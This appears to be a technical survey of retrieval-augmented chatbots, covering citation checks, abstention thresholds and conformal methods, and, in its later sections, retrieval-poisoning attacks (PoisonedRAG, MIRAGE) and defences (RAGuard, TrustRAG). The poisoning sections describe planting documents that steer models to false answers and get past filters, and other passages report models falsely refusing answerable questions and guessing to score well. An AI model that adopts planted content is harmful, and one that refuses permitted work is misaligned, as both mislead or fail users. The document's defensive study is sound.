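The evidence on whether to add citations during or after writing seems contradictory at first. Gao and colleagues had ChatGPT answer ASQA questions from memory, then cited the best-matching passage for each sentence. These answers were almost as correct as those written from the passages (38.3% against 40.4%), but their citation recall was only 26.7%, compared with 73.6%. Many sentences were true but resembled none of the retrieved passages.

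Saxena, Padia and colleagues (2025), in *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation*, favour post-hoc citation, which attaches citations after the answer is written. They compared four post-hoc methods with four that cite during generation, nearly all using the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model. On ALCE, the most elaborate post-hoc method included 75% of the reference citations, compared with 37% for its generation-time counterpart. Two library experts found every claim properly supported in 78% of answers with post-hoc citations and 69% of those with generation-time citations, averaged over all methods and datasets. On FEVER, a dataset of claims to fact-check, citing during generation did better on one measure, "citation correctness", scoring 94% against 75%.

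That last score is hard to interpret. Saxena and colleagues define citation correctness as the harmonic mean of precision and recall, and they define recall in almost the same words as another measure, the share of reference citations included. On FEVER, the method with 94% correctness included only 27% of the reference citations, so by those definitions it could score at most 43%. The elaborate methods also differ in how they retrieve and how often they check, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of timing.

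Where the draft came from probably matters more. In the test by Gao and colleagues, ChatGPT wrote its draft without using the passages, so the second step had to find support for it afterwards. This risks citations like the one Wallat and colleagues describe, of a night-life guide for Germany's capital. *SoK* lists the same failure, in which a system pairs claims with irrelevant evidence to satisfy a formatting requirement. If the operator attaches citations afterwards, the draft should already be based on the passages, and each match needs its own support check.

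### VeriCite

*VeriCite* (Qian, Fan and colleagues, 2025) combines citing during generation with checks on the evidence. A model first answers from all five retrieved passages, with citations. The entailment model TRUE then checks whether the cited passages support each sentence, and the system discards the sentences that fail. For the tenant's question, this step should remove the "30 days" claim.

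The model then takes the passages one at a time, decides whether each is useful and, if so, answers the question from that passage alone. TRUE checks these sentences too. Because each answer draws on a single passage, the software can add the citations itself. In the last stage, the model merges all the remaining sentences into one answer, removing repetition and combining citations. The prompt instructs it to preserve their meaning, but no entailment check follows the merge, so an error made there would reach the reader.

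Qian and colleagues tested VeriCite with five open models of 7 to 14 billion parameters on four datasets. Compared with simply prompting for citations, it raised the average citation F1 by 6 to 12 points, depending on the model, while average correctness moved by less than one point. They also removed parts of the system in turn, using Llama3-8B on ASQA:

| Version | Correctness | Citation F1 |
|---|---|---|
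| Full system | 41.63 | 77.73 |
| Without the first draft | 39.24 | 73.55 |
| Without the passage-by-passage answers | 38.57 | 75.43 |
| Without the entailment check | 41.59 | 68.91 |

Removing the entailment check lowered citation quality by almost nine points and left correctness practically unchanged. The experiment leaves open whether the check also makes the answers more truthful, because correctness on ASQA is the share of reference answers that appear word for word in the response. Deleting an extra false sentence therefore doesn't raise the score.

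### CiteGuard-RAG

CiteGuard-RAG, the system of Barua and colleagues, can refuse to deliver an answer that fails its checks. It works as follows:

1. The retriever ranks passages by a weighted score, 65% embedding similarity and 35% word matching with BM25. The software removes near-duplicates and gives the model up to four passages. If the evidence is insufficient, the system refuses immediately with a fixed sentence.
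2. The model drafts an answer. Its prompt tells it to use only these passages, to cite them, and to refuse if they are insufficient.
3. The software splits the draft into sentences. Each must cite one of the supplied passages and reach either 0.10 in word overlap or 0.40 in embedding similarity.
4. If every sentence passes, the system delivers the answer.
5. If any sentence fails, the model writes one new draft with the results of the check in its input. The system delivers this draft if it passes and refuses if it does not.

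Barua and colleagues chose the thresholds in pilot runs, aiming to block unsupported statements without rejecting paraphrases. But a sentence passes if it reaches just one of them. An eight-word sentence that shares only one word with its source has an overlap of 0.125 and passes, even if its similarity is zero.

The main test used 150 questions about 18 housing-law documents, and 27 of the questions had no answer in the documents. Barua and colleagues then tried the system on 200 questions about privacy policies from the PrivacyQA dataset and 50 questions about contracts from the CUAD dataset.

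| Result | Housing law | Privacy policies | Contracts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citation validity | 98.3% | 100% | 100% |
| Evidence support | 98.3% | 81.3% | 36.0% |
| Answer accuracy | 98.3% | 68.5% | 54.0% |
| Refused when it should have | 96.4% | 76.5% | 92.0% |
| False refusals | 1.8% | 18.7% | 56.0% |

On contracts, CiteGuard-RAG's citations were all valid and its retriever always found the relevant text, yet the system refused more than half the questions it could have answered. Barua and colleagues attribute this to the task, since CUAD requires extracting particular clauses and CiteGuard-RAG was built to answer ordinary questions. An operator who moved the system from tenancy law to tenancy contracts might well have the same problem, and checking citation validity would not reveal it.

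The low evidence support on contracts seems to come more from these refusals than from bad answers. On privacy policies, evidence support and false refusals add up to exactly 100%, which suggests that the researchers counted each false refusal as unsupported and that every other answer passed. On contracts they add up to 92%. Even so, 6% of the final responses on contracts contained unsupported claims, which the checks were meant to stop.

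In the housing-law results, the 98.3% grounded accuracy is weak evidence for what the checks contribute. Barua and colleagues conclude that the checks are essential because switching them off cut grounded accuracy to 8.7% and citation validity to 12.3%. But with the checks on, the system asked for a second draft on only 0.9% of questions and seldom refused wrongly. Checks that change so few answers cannot account for a difference of nearly 90 percentage points, so switching them off must have changed something else too, perhaps the prompt or the scoring. The percentages also don't quite fit the question counts, as no whole number out of 27 gives 96.4%.

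### One check as both gate and yardstick

CiteGuard-RAG's evidence support rate measures how often final answers pass the word-overlap or similarity check. The system already applies those checks before delivery, so a high rate shows little more than that the checks ran. If the chatbot answered "30 days" and cited the old leaflet, the answer would pass the check and count towards the support rate. Barua and colleagues acknowledge that their figure of 0.0% hallucinations on housing law means only that their checks detected no unsupported claims.

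Gao and colleagues measured how much this overlap can distort a result. They had ChatGPT write four answers to each question and kept the one with the highest citation recall, as scored by TRUE. They then compared TRUE's scores with those of human raters on ASQA:

| Method | Recall according to TRUE | Recall according to people |
|---|---|---|
| One answer | 75.3% | 74.7% |
| Best of four, chosen by TRUE | 83.9% | 79.3% |

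For single answers, TRUE's scores were close to those of human raters. When answers were selected by their TRUE score, TRUE rated them 4.6 points higher than people did. Selection improved the answers by 8.6 points on TRUE's scores but by 4.6 on the human ratings, so about half of the apparent gain was real. The gap arises because selecting by TRUE's score favours answers that TRUE overrates as well as answers that are well supported.

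The same distortion may affect VeriCite. It uses TRUE as its gate and reports the ALCE citation measures, which Gao and colleagues compute with TRUE. *Learning Fine-Grained Grounded Citations for Attributed Large Language Models* (2024), which uses the same benchmark, also computes them with TRUE. If Qian and colleagues did the same, part of their gain in citation F1 comes from using one model both to check citations and to score them. This would also affect their comparison of verifiers on 200 ASQA questions, where citation F1 was 80.1 with TRUE, 79.2 with DeepSeek-R1 and 73.0 with the 8-billion-parameter Llama. They chose TRUE because it performed about as well as DeepSeek-R1 at much lower cost, but a different scoring method might have put DeepSeek-R1 clearly ahead.

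An operator can avoid the problem by having people rate a random sample of answers without seeing the verifier's decisions. The sample should include blocked drafts, because otherwise the operator cannot estimate how many good answers the check blocked.

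## Declining to answer when evidence or confidence is low

When a citation check blocks a draft, the tenant gets no answer. Designers who favour abstention want this to happen whenever the system's estimated chance of being right is too low, because they think a wrong answer can do more harm than no answer. A tenant whom the chatbot refers to an adviser loses some time, while one who believes the wrong answer of "30 days" waits nine days too long before chasing a landlord who is already late. Abstention can also do harm, because a false refusal withholds help that the documents could have given. A chatbot that refused every question would be useless, even though it would never mislead anyone.

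### Why models guess

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, compare a language model to a student taking an exam that gives one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank. The student should always guess, because an answer with any chance p of being right earns p points on average, while a blank earns 0. Of the ten widely used benchmarks they examined, nine mark answers as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a graded scale, but "I don't know" may still score below a fair answer that contains invented details. Developers use such scores to compare models and training methods, so a method that makes a model more cautious can appear to make it worse.

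Retrieval doesn't remove the incentive to guess. If the search finds only the leaflet on lodging a deposit, a model graded on accuracy still scores higher on average by answering "30 days" than by declining. Kalai and colleagues make this point explicitly about RAG.

The proof shows what a scoring rule rewards, not how much of any model's guessing the rule has caused. The same group's next paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), shows how misleading the rule can be. It reports that OpenAI's o4-mini is slightly more accurate than GPT-5-mini on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. But o4-mini answers almost everything and is wrong more than three quarters of the time, while GPT-5-mini abstains often and makes far fewer errors.

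### When an answer is worth giving

A penalty for errors changes the best strategy. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0, and an error loses t/(1 − t) points, where t is a number between 0 and 1. If the answer has probability p of being correct, its expected score is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

Multiplying the expected score by 1 − t, which is positive, gives p(1 − t) − (1 − p)t = p − t. The expected score is therefore above zero exactly when p is greater than t, so the system should answer only if its confidence exceeds t.

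With t = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. At a confidence of 0.8, answering scores 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points on average, so the chatbot should answer. At 0.7, answering scores 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2, so it should abstain. The 2025 paper misprints this penalty as 2, which would make guessing worthwhile at any confidence above 67%, but the 2026 paper has the correct figure. With t = 0, the score is ordinary accuracy, and the chatbot should always guess.

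An operator would set the confidence threshold for answering according to the harm a wrong answer does. If a wrong deadline is L times as bad as a right one is good, the threshold is L/(1 + L), so the chatbot needs 90% confidence when L is 9. This formula assumes that abstaining is worth nothing. If the chatbot can refer the tenant to an adviser, abstaining might be worth 0.2 points, compared with 1 point for a right answer. With a 3-point penalty for a wrong answer, the threshold then rises from 75% to 80%.

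Kalai and colleagues propose stating the scoring rule in the question, so that a model can adjust to the stakes. When they tested this on SimpleQA with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, the models abstained more as the stated threshold rose. But with penalties of 3 and 9 for a wrong answer, all four still scored below zero, which is worse than replying "I don't know" to every question. An operator who writes "answer only if you are 75% sure" into the prompt can therefore expect many answers that fall short of that standard.

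### Coverage against selective accuracy

For a system that may abstain, coverage is the share of questions it answers, and selective accuracy is the share of those answers that are correct. Raising the confidence threshold for answering lowers coverage and, if the confidence estimate is reasonably accurate, raises selective accuracy.

The 2026 study includes an example. The researchers had each model answer every question twice and then judge whether its two answers were consistent. If they were, the system gave the first answer, and otherwise it abstained. The published scores imply roughly these figures, before and after adding the check:

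| Model | Coverage | Selective accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99% → 70% | 72% → 87% |
| GPT-5 | 93% → 56% | 53% → 75% |
| Grok 4 | 96% → 51% | 51% → 71% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 67% → 54% | 55% → 63% |

For GPT-5, the check cut wrong answers from about 44% of all questions to about 14%. It also withheld some correct answers, so accuracy fell from 49% to 42%. Accuracy fell for the other three models as well, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected the check. But with a penalty of one point per error, the check improved every model's score.

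Neither number means much alone. A system can reach almost any selective accuracy by answering only the easiest questions, so a fair comparison between models holds coverage fixed. The rows above don't allow this, and Kalai and colleagues warn that they used default settings and did not equalise cost.

### Signals that an answer may be wrong

To apply a threshold, the system needs an estimate of p. One candidate is the retrieval score, which requires no extra computation because the system already has it. A very low top score suggests that the collection contains nothing on the subject, but a high score means only that a passage resembles the question. The leaflet on lodging a deposit shares most of the vocabulary of "When do I get my deposit back?", so it would score well even though it contains no deadline. BM25 scores also tend to grow with the number of words in the question, so one cut-off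 doesn't suit both short and long questions.

The model's own confidence is a second source. Software can read it from the probabilities the model assigned to the words of its answer, or developers can prompt the model to state a percentage. Word probabilities work poorly for long answers, because a text's probability shrinks as it gets longer, whether or not it is correct. Stated percentages have other problems, and the model may also fail to act on its confidence. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) describes tests in which Gemma 27B, an open model from Google, could choose to abstain. Without instructions about a threshold, it was more likely to abstain than to answer only when its confidence was below about 39%. When the researchers specified a threshold, the model gave its own confidence too little weight. For every 10 points they raised the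 threshold, its confidence had to be about 15 points higher to keep the same chance of an answer. Comparing the confidence with the threshold in software is safer than leaving the comparison to the model.

The system can also run the same question through the model several times and count how often the answers agree. A deadline the chatbot invents might come out as 30 days, then 28, then a month from the inspection, while one it takes from the statute should be 21 days every time. This works even with a commercial model that doesn't provide its word probabilities, but it multiplies the cost of each answer.

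Finally, a separate model can check whether the passages contain enough information to answer the question. This check needs no draft answer, so the system can run it before generation and search again if the evidence is insufficient.

### What counts as sufficient context

*Sufficient Context* by Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) is the main study of this last signal. It defines passages as sufficient context for a question if some answer is plausible given the information in them. A plausible answer is one of the right kind, such as a place when the question asks for a birthplace. Applying the definition doesn't require knowing the true answer, and the answer in the passages may be false. The old leaflet that gives "14 days" is therefore sufficient context for the tenant's question.

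When judging whether passages are sufficient, the reader may combine facts from different passages but may not add a missing link, so "Bob's mother was born in New York" does not settle where Bob was born. If the question is ambiguous, the passages must both resolve the ambiguity and answer each reading. The tenant's question doesn't mention whether the landlord claims damage, but the statute is sufficient because it gives a deadline for each case. Contradictory passages are insufficient, so the statute and the old leaflet together would be insufficient unless something in them showed which was current.

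Entailment is a narrower relation than sufficiency because it requires a particular claim to test. Joren and colleagues compared several ways of judging sufficiency on 115 human-labelled examples, each a question with a set of passages. Gemini 1.5 Pro with one worked example in its prompt did best, agreeing with the human labels in 93% of cases, compared with 87% without the example. It was prompted to list the questions a reader would have to settle, answer them step by step, and then give a verdict. FLAMe, a smaller model built for evaluation tasks, reached 88%. The entailment model TRUE reached 83%, even though it was also given the correct answers. With so few cases, the best rater's true accuracy could reasonably be anywhere from 87% to 96%.

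### How models behave when passages fall short

Joren and colleagues tested models on 452 questions from FreshQA, which covers changing facts, and 500 each from HotpotQA and Musique, which test whether a model can combine several facts. Adding passages made the models abstain less. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's abstention rate fell from 84.1% without passages to 52% with them, GPT-4o's from 34.4% to 31.2%, and Gemini 1.5 Pro's from 100% to 18.6%. The researchers suggest that any context may make a model more confident.

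That fall is weaker evidence of a fault than it appears. Gemini's 100% comes from FreshQA, where refusing to state a changing fact from memory is sensible. The passages were sufficient for 77.4% of the FreshQA questions, so most of those refusals should have become answers. The 52% for Claude is also hard to reconcile with the same paper's accuracy figures, in which Claude answers about half or more of the questions correctly on every dataset.

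What the models did with insufficient passages is more informative. These are the results on the 115 questions with human labels:

| Model | Sufficient: correct / abstained / wrong | Insufficient: correct / abstained / wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 84.1% / 1.6% / 14.3% | 9.6% / 50.0% / 40.4% |
| GPT-4o | 82.5% / 4.8% / 12.7% | 23.1% / 61.5% / 15.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85.7% / 11.1% / 3.2% | 9.6% / 53.8% / 36.5% |
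| Gemma 2 27B | 71.4% / 3.2% / 25.4% | 9.6% / 55.8% / 34.6% |

Each model abstained on at least half of the questions whose passages were insufficient, but all except GPT-4o answered more than a third of them incorrectly. Better retrieval would not remove every error. Even when the passages were sufficient, Gemini and GPT-4o answered about one in seven or eight questions incorrectly and seldom abstained.

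On the three larger datasets, the stronger models correctly answered 35% to 62% of the questions whose passages were insufficient. Some of those questions had yes-or-no answers, which a guess gets right half the time. In others, the passages supplied part of a chain of facts and the model had learned the rest in training. Sometimes the rater or the grader had made a mistake. The much lower rates in the table suggest that the 35% to 62% range depends heavily on the choice of questions.

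Whether these correct answers are worth keeping depends on what the operator wants. Joren and colleagues count them as a reason against abstaining every time the rater finds the passages insufficient, since that would lose them all. An operator applying the closed-book rule would want the system to withhold the ones that aren't grounded in the passages.

### Combining the signals

Joren and colleagues prefer to use sufficiency as one signal alongside the model's confidence. For open models, they sampled 20 answers per question and asked the model five times whether the answer was correct. That was too expensive with commercial models, so there they asked for the two most likely answers with a probability for each and kept the higher one. FLAMe supplied the sufficiency label. A logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum into a probability, then predicted errors from

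w₀ + w₁ × confidence + w₂ × sufficiency

where sufficiency is 1 or 0 and the weights come from past examples. The system abstains when the predicted risk of an error is too high, and an operator can move that limit without retraining the model that writes the answers.

In the favourable cases, adding the sufficiency label raised selective accuracy by 2% to 10% over confidence alone at the same coverage. The largest gain was for Gemma 27B on HotpotQA, when it answered only the questions with the best scores. Gemini 1.5 Pro gained over 5% on the same dataset at about 70% coverage. Gemma was right only 18.4% of the time overall on Musique, and there the fitted weight on sufficiency was zero, so the label made no difference.

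FLAMe can read only a little text at once, which makes the sufficiency label less reliable. The passages were split into chunks of 1,600 tokens, and the whole set was labelled sufficient if any chunk was. An answer that needs facts from two chunks can therefore look unsupported. The opposite error could occur in the tenant's case. If the statute were in one chunk and the old leaflet in another, each chunk would be labelled sufficient and the contradiction between them would be missed.

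### Training a model to say "I don't know"

A 24-billion-parameter rater is an expensive companion for a small model, so Joren and colleagues also tried to train the habit of abstaining into Mistral 7B. They fine-tuned it on 2,000 questions with passages, in three versions. One kept all the correct answers. Another replaced 400 of them, chosen at random, with "I don't know", and the last replaced 400 whose passages were insufficient. The results on Musique were poor:

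| Version | Correct | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 28.8% | 11.8% | 59.4% |
| Correct answers only | 31.4% | 0% | 68.6% |
| "I don't know" on random questions | 23.0% | 1.2% | 75.8% |
| "I don't know" where passages were insufficient | 23.0% | 2.2% | 74.8% |

After training on examples of abstention, the model abstained less than before, and the same happened on HotpotQA. The design of the experiment may explain part of this. The researchers saved the model at two points in training and kept whichever version gave more correct answers, which favours guessing in the way Kalai and colleagues describe. The training examples were also inconsistent. In the Musique test set, 55.4% of questions had insufficient passages. If the training questions were similar, about 1,100 of the 2,000 also had insufficient passages. Only 400 of those trained the model to abstain, and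 the other 700 or so trained it to answer anyway.

These results therefore don't rule out training for abstention. GRACE, which rewarded the model for declaring that evidence was missing, had better results on questions like those it was trained on.

### Newer models

All the models in *Sufficient Context* date from 2024, and nobody seems to have published a full repeat of the analysis on current ones. *Retrieval Augmented Question Answering* (2025) studies the same tendency to invent answers from insufficient passages, but uses Gemini 1.5 Pro and acknowledges that the Gemini 3 family is better.

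*LIT-RAGBench* (2026) partly fills the gap by testing models from 2025 in Japanese and English. When the evidence was insufficient, many models still produced plausible statements that the passages didn't support. When sources contradicted each other, many relied on one without checking it against the rest. Claude Sonnet 4 detected the contradiction and abstained in every such task, but it also had the highest rate of false refusals. It abstained on 25.9% of the questions it had enough information to answer, compared with 6.5% for GPT-5 and 4.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The rate for the small Llama 3.1 8B was 21.3%, probably because its weaker reasoning led it to abstain on hard questions.

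With differences this large, replacing one model with another also changes how often the chatbot refuses, even if the prompt stays the same. Operators have to set the threshold by testing the system in use.

### Setting a threshold from known mistakes

An operator with a record of past mistakes can use conformal prediction to choose a threshold with a statistical guarantee. The method needs no assumption about how the scores are distributed and works with any of the signals above.

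Suppose that reviewers have found 25 wrong answers in the chatbot's logs, each with a confidence score, and the operator wants to withhold at least 90% of future wrong answers. If the next wrong answer arises in the same way as the 25 known ones, its score is equally likely to take any rank among the 26. If the system withholds every answer that scores at or below the kth lowest of the known mistakes, it will catch the new one with a probability of at least k/26.

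For k = 23 that is 88.5%, which is too low. For k = 24 it is 92.3%, so the operator should withhold every answer that scores at or below the 24th lowest. In general, with n known mistakes and a tolerated miss rate of α,

k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up

and here 26 × 0.9 = 23.4, which rounds up to 24. With fewer than nine known mistakes, k would exceed n, and the only way to guarantee 90% would be to withhold everything. Goo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis*, give this proof for flagging unsupported citations, and it carries over to wrong answers without change.

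The guarantee covers only the share of wrong answers that the system catches. How many correct answers it also withholds depends on the score. Suppose the chatbot would get 80 of 100 questions right. A good score might let through 70 of the correct answers and 2 of the wrong ones, for a coverage of 72% and a selective accuracy of 97%. With a random score, the same rule would withhold about 92% of all answers. It would still meet its target for catching wrong answers, but the chatbot would answer only about 8 questions and get 80% of those right, the same accuracy as without a threshold.

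The 90% is also an average over the different sets of 25 mistakes that reviewers might have found. By the same rank argument, about 27% of those sets would produce a threshold that catches less than 90% of mistakes in the long run. Labelling more mistakes makes a large shortfall less likely.

The method's weak point is its assumption that new mistakes resemble the labelled ones. Formally, the old and new cases must be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally probable. This assumption can fail when tenancy law is reformed, when the retriever is replaced, or when users ask a rush of questions about rent increases but the chatbot's labelled mistakes all concern deposits. The formula does not detect such changes, so the operator has to keep labelling new answers and recomputing the threshold.

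### Conformal abstention

Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention*, control a different quantity: the share of all questions that end in a wrong answer reaching the user. Their method needs a set of n questions with known correct answers, and it chooses the lowest threshold for which

(wrong answers delivered + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

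The extra 1 in the numerator allows for the next answer being wrong. With 99 labelled questions and a limit of 10%, the threshold can let through at most nine errors, because (9 + 1)/100 = 10%.

An operator could easily misread this limit because it counts errors as a share of all questions, including those the system doesn't answer. If the chatbot answered only half of the questions, it could stay within a 10% limit while 20% of its answers were wrong.

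Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues based the score on agreement between answers. They had Gemini Pro generate one main answer and ten more with some randomness, then used it to count how many of the ten matched the main answer in meaning.

The tests of the method used no retrieved documents. One dataset, Temporal Sequences, contains puzzles about when a person could have visited a place. With 3,200 labelled questions and a 10% limit on wrong answers, the system abstained on about 11% of new questions and answered 6.5% wrongly, so about 93% of the answers it gave were right. With word probabilities as the score, it also stayed within the limit but abstained on 22%, probably because answers in this dataset can be long. On TriviaQA, where answers are short, the two scores did about equally well.

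Small labelled sets gave erratic results. With 15 labelled questions, the system abstained on 58% of new ones on average, but with 20 it abstained on only 13.5%. The rate fell because the formula gives a single delivered error less weight in a larger set. One error among 15 questions gives 2/16 = 12.5%, which exceeds the limit, so the threshold must exclude every known error. One error among 20 gives 2/21 = 9.5%, which is within the limit.

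The guarantee also depends on the grader used to identify wrong answers. On Temporal Sequences, the grader was a language model. Based on its calibration on 100 hand-checked answers, the true error rate could be up to 5 percentage points above the measured rate.

Agreement between repeated answers cannot reveal an error that the model makes every time, as Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues acknowledge. Retrieval can cause such errors because every repeated answer draws on the same passages. If the retriever returns only the old leaflet, the chatbot will probably answer "14 days" all eleven times. The retrieval score and the model's reported confidence will both be high, and the rater will correctly judge the context sufficient. This error would rank near the top of the operator's labelled mistakes, and a threshold strict enough to withhold it would also withhold most of the correct answers.

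## Treating retrieved documents as untrusted

The closed-book rule, citation checks and abstention all assume the retrieved documents are correct, so none of them stops the model from answering "14 days" when the retriever returns only the old leaflet. Designers who distrust the documents argue that this assumption lets anyone who can write to the collection change the answers, and that an accurate citation to a planted page makes a false answer more convincing.

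### What an attacker needs

A threat model describes what an attacker knows, wants and can do. In research on planted facts, the attacker can usually add documents to the collection but cannot alter the retriever, the model or the user's question. Chen, He and colleagues (2026) point out in *MIRAGE* that many systems automatically collect pages from forums, code repositories and social media, so publishing a page can be enough to add a document. The attacker usually wants the system to give a particular false answer, such as "90 days" for the tenant's question, though some attackers try to make it refuse instead.

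A planted document succeeds only if the retriever returns it and the model adopts its content. The chance of success is therefore

P(success) = P(retrieved) × P(adopted, if retrieved)

Zou, Geng and colleagues set out both conditions in *PoisonedRAG* (2024), the founding study of this kind of attack. Their attacker knows the target question in advance, chooses a false answer and adds five documents that support it. About 90% of these attacks succeeded in collections of millions of texts. A large collection gives little protection because the model reads only the few top-ranked passages, and five planted documents can fill all those places.

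An attacker often needs only one or two planted documents. Zhou, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *TrustRAG*, tested the attack on Llama 3.1 8B with five retrieved passages per question. On Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches, the model gave the attacker's answer 73% of the time with one planted document, 93% with two and 98% with five.

### One document and an unknown question

An attacker rarely knows exactly what users will type. In MIRAGE, the attacker knows nothing about the users' questions, the collection, the retriever or the model, and can add only one document. The attacker drafts it from a genuine document on the subject and tests the drafts on publicly available models.

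Chen and colleagues ran 1,000 trials on each of three collections. In every trial, the collection held one genuine source for the answer and one planted document contradicting it, and the attacker had not seen the test question. GPT-4o mini answered from five retrieved passages. On biomedical literature, the retriever returned the planted document in 75.7% of trials, and the model adopted the false claim in 78.3% of those, so the attack succeeded in about 59% of all trials. It succeeded in about 75% of trials on news events and 96% on financial reports.

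Adding correct documents weakens the attack, but slowly. Raising the number of biomedical documents with the right answer from one to five lowered the adoption rate from 78.3% to 63.0%. Raising the number of planted documents to five instead increased the rate to 90.2%.

An operator might hope to dilute a planted document by retrieving more passages. The published figures for the biomedical collection suggest that this doesn't help:

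| Passages retrieved | Planted document retrieved | False claim adopted, if retrieved | Overall success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 75.7% | 78.3% | 59% |
| 10 | 85.9% | 68.1% | 58% |
| 20 | 95.1% | 62.8% | 60% |

Retrieving more passages makes the planted document more likely to be among them but makes the model less likely to adopt its false claim, and the two effects cancel out. The attack worked on GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, and also on the newer Gemini 2.5 Flash. Gemini adopted the false claim in 85.9% of cases when the attacker had prepared the document with another company's open model.

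### Controlling what enters the collection

The surest way to keep planted pages out of answers is to control what enters the collection. The operator of the tenant's chatbot can accept only statutes and official leaflets, restrict who may edit them, and require a second person to approve every new or changed document before it is added. This suits a system with a narrow subject. A product that searches the open web can't review its sources this way, and even a housing charity may want advice articles from outside. Approved sources can also be wrong, as the old leaflet is, and anyone can edit some of them, such as Wikipedia.

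The remaining risk is easier to manage if the software records, for each passage, where the document came from, when the system fetched it and who last changed it. The operator can then rank the statute above a blog, retire leaflets older than the last reform, and remove everything that came from a compromised site.

A document's origin has to be recorded separately from its text, because anyone can write a false claim of authority into the text. Chen and colleagues tested this on GPT-5 by putting two false reports on a website they controlled and adding them to the model's pool of search results. One report said that nobody on board was hurt in a plane crash, although Reuters had reported five injured passengers. GPT-5 identified the conflict but preferred the planted page because it referred to official bulletins, which did not exist, and described the Reuters figure as a possible early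 account. Two staged cases can't establish how often this happens, but they show that a capable model can judge a source by what the source says about itself. A stored record of the page's origin could have helped to prevent this error.

### Filtering suspicious passages

A filter between retrieval and generation can look for signs of tampering. One common sign is high perplexity, which means that a language model finds the text hard to predict. For a passage of n words, its logarithm is

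f = −(1/n) × Σ log p(word | preceding words)

where p is the probability that the model gives to each word. Clumsy or machine-optimised text tends to have a high f. A single figure for the whole passage can hide an odd section inside a fluent one, however.

RAGuard, a filter by Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation against Poisoning Attacks*, therefore examines each half of a passage separately. It works as follows:

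1. The retriever returns more passages than the model will read, to raise the share of clean ones.
2. The software splits each passage in two and computes f for both halves. It removes the passage if the two values differ unusually or if either is unusually high.
3. It also removes passages whose embeddings are unusually similar to the question, since attackers often copy the question's wording to get a high rank.
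4. The model receives the best of the remaining passages.

"Unusual" means beyond a chosen percentile, such as the outermost 2.5%, of a random sample from the collection. That standard is sensible for perplexity but doubtful for similarity. Any passage ranked near the top of a large collection, including the statute on deposits, will resemble the question more than almost every random passage. An operator would do better to set the similarity threshold from passages that the retriever returned for ordinary questions.

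RAGuard has a mathematical guarantee of accuracy, but the proof assumes that the model answers correctly whenever more than half of its passages are clean. MIRAGE contradicts this assumption, because a single planted document among five often decided the answer. Even if the assumption held, the published formula would guarantee an accuracy of at most about 3% with five passages.

In the MIRAGE experiments, the usual filters did little against well-written falsehoods. Perplexity, measured over whole documents, did not distinguish planted documents from genuine ones, though comparing the halves of each document might catch a few. When GPT-4o mini was asked to judge whether each document was an attack, it flagged only 2.6% of the planted ones and 1.1% of PoisonedRAG's, although it caught every document that consisted of machine-optimised gibberish. Having a model rewrite the retrieved documents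 before use lowered the adoption rate only from 78.3% to 74.4%, since a faithful paraphrase keeps the false claim. Warning the answering model about suspicious documents lowered it to 73.1%. A stronger model judge might do better, but if it didn't know the law, it would still have no reason to reject a well-written page that wrongly gives landlords 90 days.

### Comparing the passages with one another

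Planted documents may be detectable as a group even when each one looks normal. If an attacker generates five pages to support the same false answer, the pages' embeddings tend to be closer together than those of independently written pages. Zhou and colleagues' proposed defence, TrustRAG, first splits the retrieved passages into two clusters by their embeddings and discards a cluster whose members are suspiciously alike. It also checks for shared wording so that it doesn't discard a cluster with only one planted document among clean ones.

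A lone planted document therefore gets through this stage and has to be handled in a second one. There, the model writes down what it already knows about the question, compares this with the remaining passages, and sets aside conflicting or irrelevant ones. It then decides whether to answer from the passages or from its own knowledge, though the closed-book rule would forbid using its own knowledge.

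How much each stage helps depends on how many passages the attacker plants. On Natural Questions with Llama 3.1 8B, clustering alone cut the attack success rate from 93% to 2% when two of the five passages were planted. With one planted passage, clustering only cut the rate from 73% to 50%, and the second stage brought it down to 9%. The full system makes three model calls per question and takes about twice as long as ordinary RAG.

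Clustering can also discard good evidence, because honest documents on the same subject may resemble each other. In a test with no attack, Jung, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *CamoDocs*, ran TrustRAG on NeoQA, a set of questions about fictional events that no model can know from training. TrustRAG removed 91.5% of the retrieved documents, and the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B fell from 29.1% to 5.8%, slightly above the 3.3% it reached with no documents. They tried a wide range of similarity thresholds, and none brought accuracy above 12.6%.

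TrustRAG removed only 12.8% of the documents on HotpotQA, whose Wikipedia facts are familiar to most models, and accuracy fell from 49.1% to 43.7%. Tests on well-known facts can therefore hide most of the damage from removing documents, because the model can answer from memory. The tenant's chatbot is probably closer to NeoQA, since a model is unlikely to know the current deadline in every jurisdiction and several official pages may state it in nearly the same words.

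### Answering from each passage separately

When all the passages share one input, a single persuasive document can influence how the model reads the rest. Some defences prevent this by having the model answer from each passage separately, so that a planted document can change only one answer, and then combining the answers.

Suppose the chatbot retrieves ten passages, and the ten separate answers are seven for A ("21 days"), two for B ("90 days") and one abstention. The answer with the most votes wins. An attacker who gains control of some of these passages does the most damage by turning votes for A into votes for B:

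| Passages corrupted | Votes for A | Votes for B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 2 | A |
| 1 | 6 | 3 | A |
| 2 | 5 | 4 | A |
| 3 | 4 | 5 | B |

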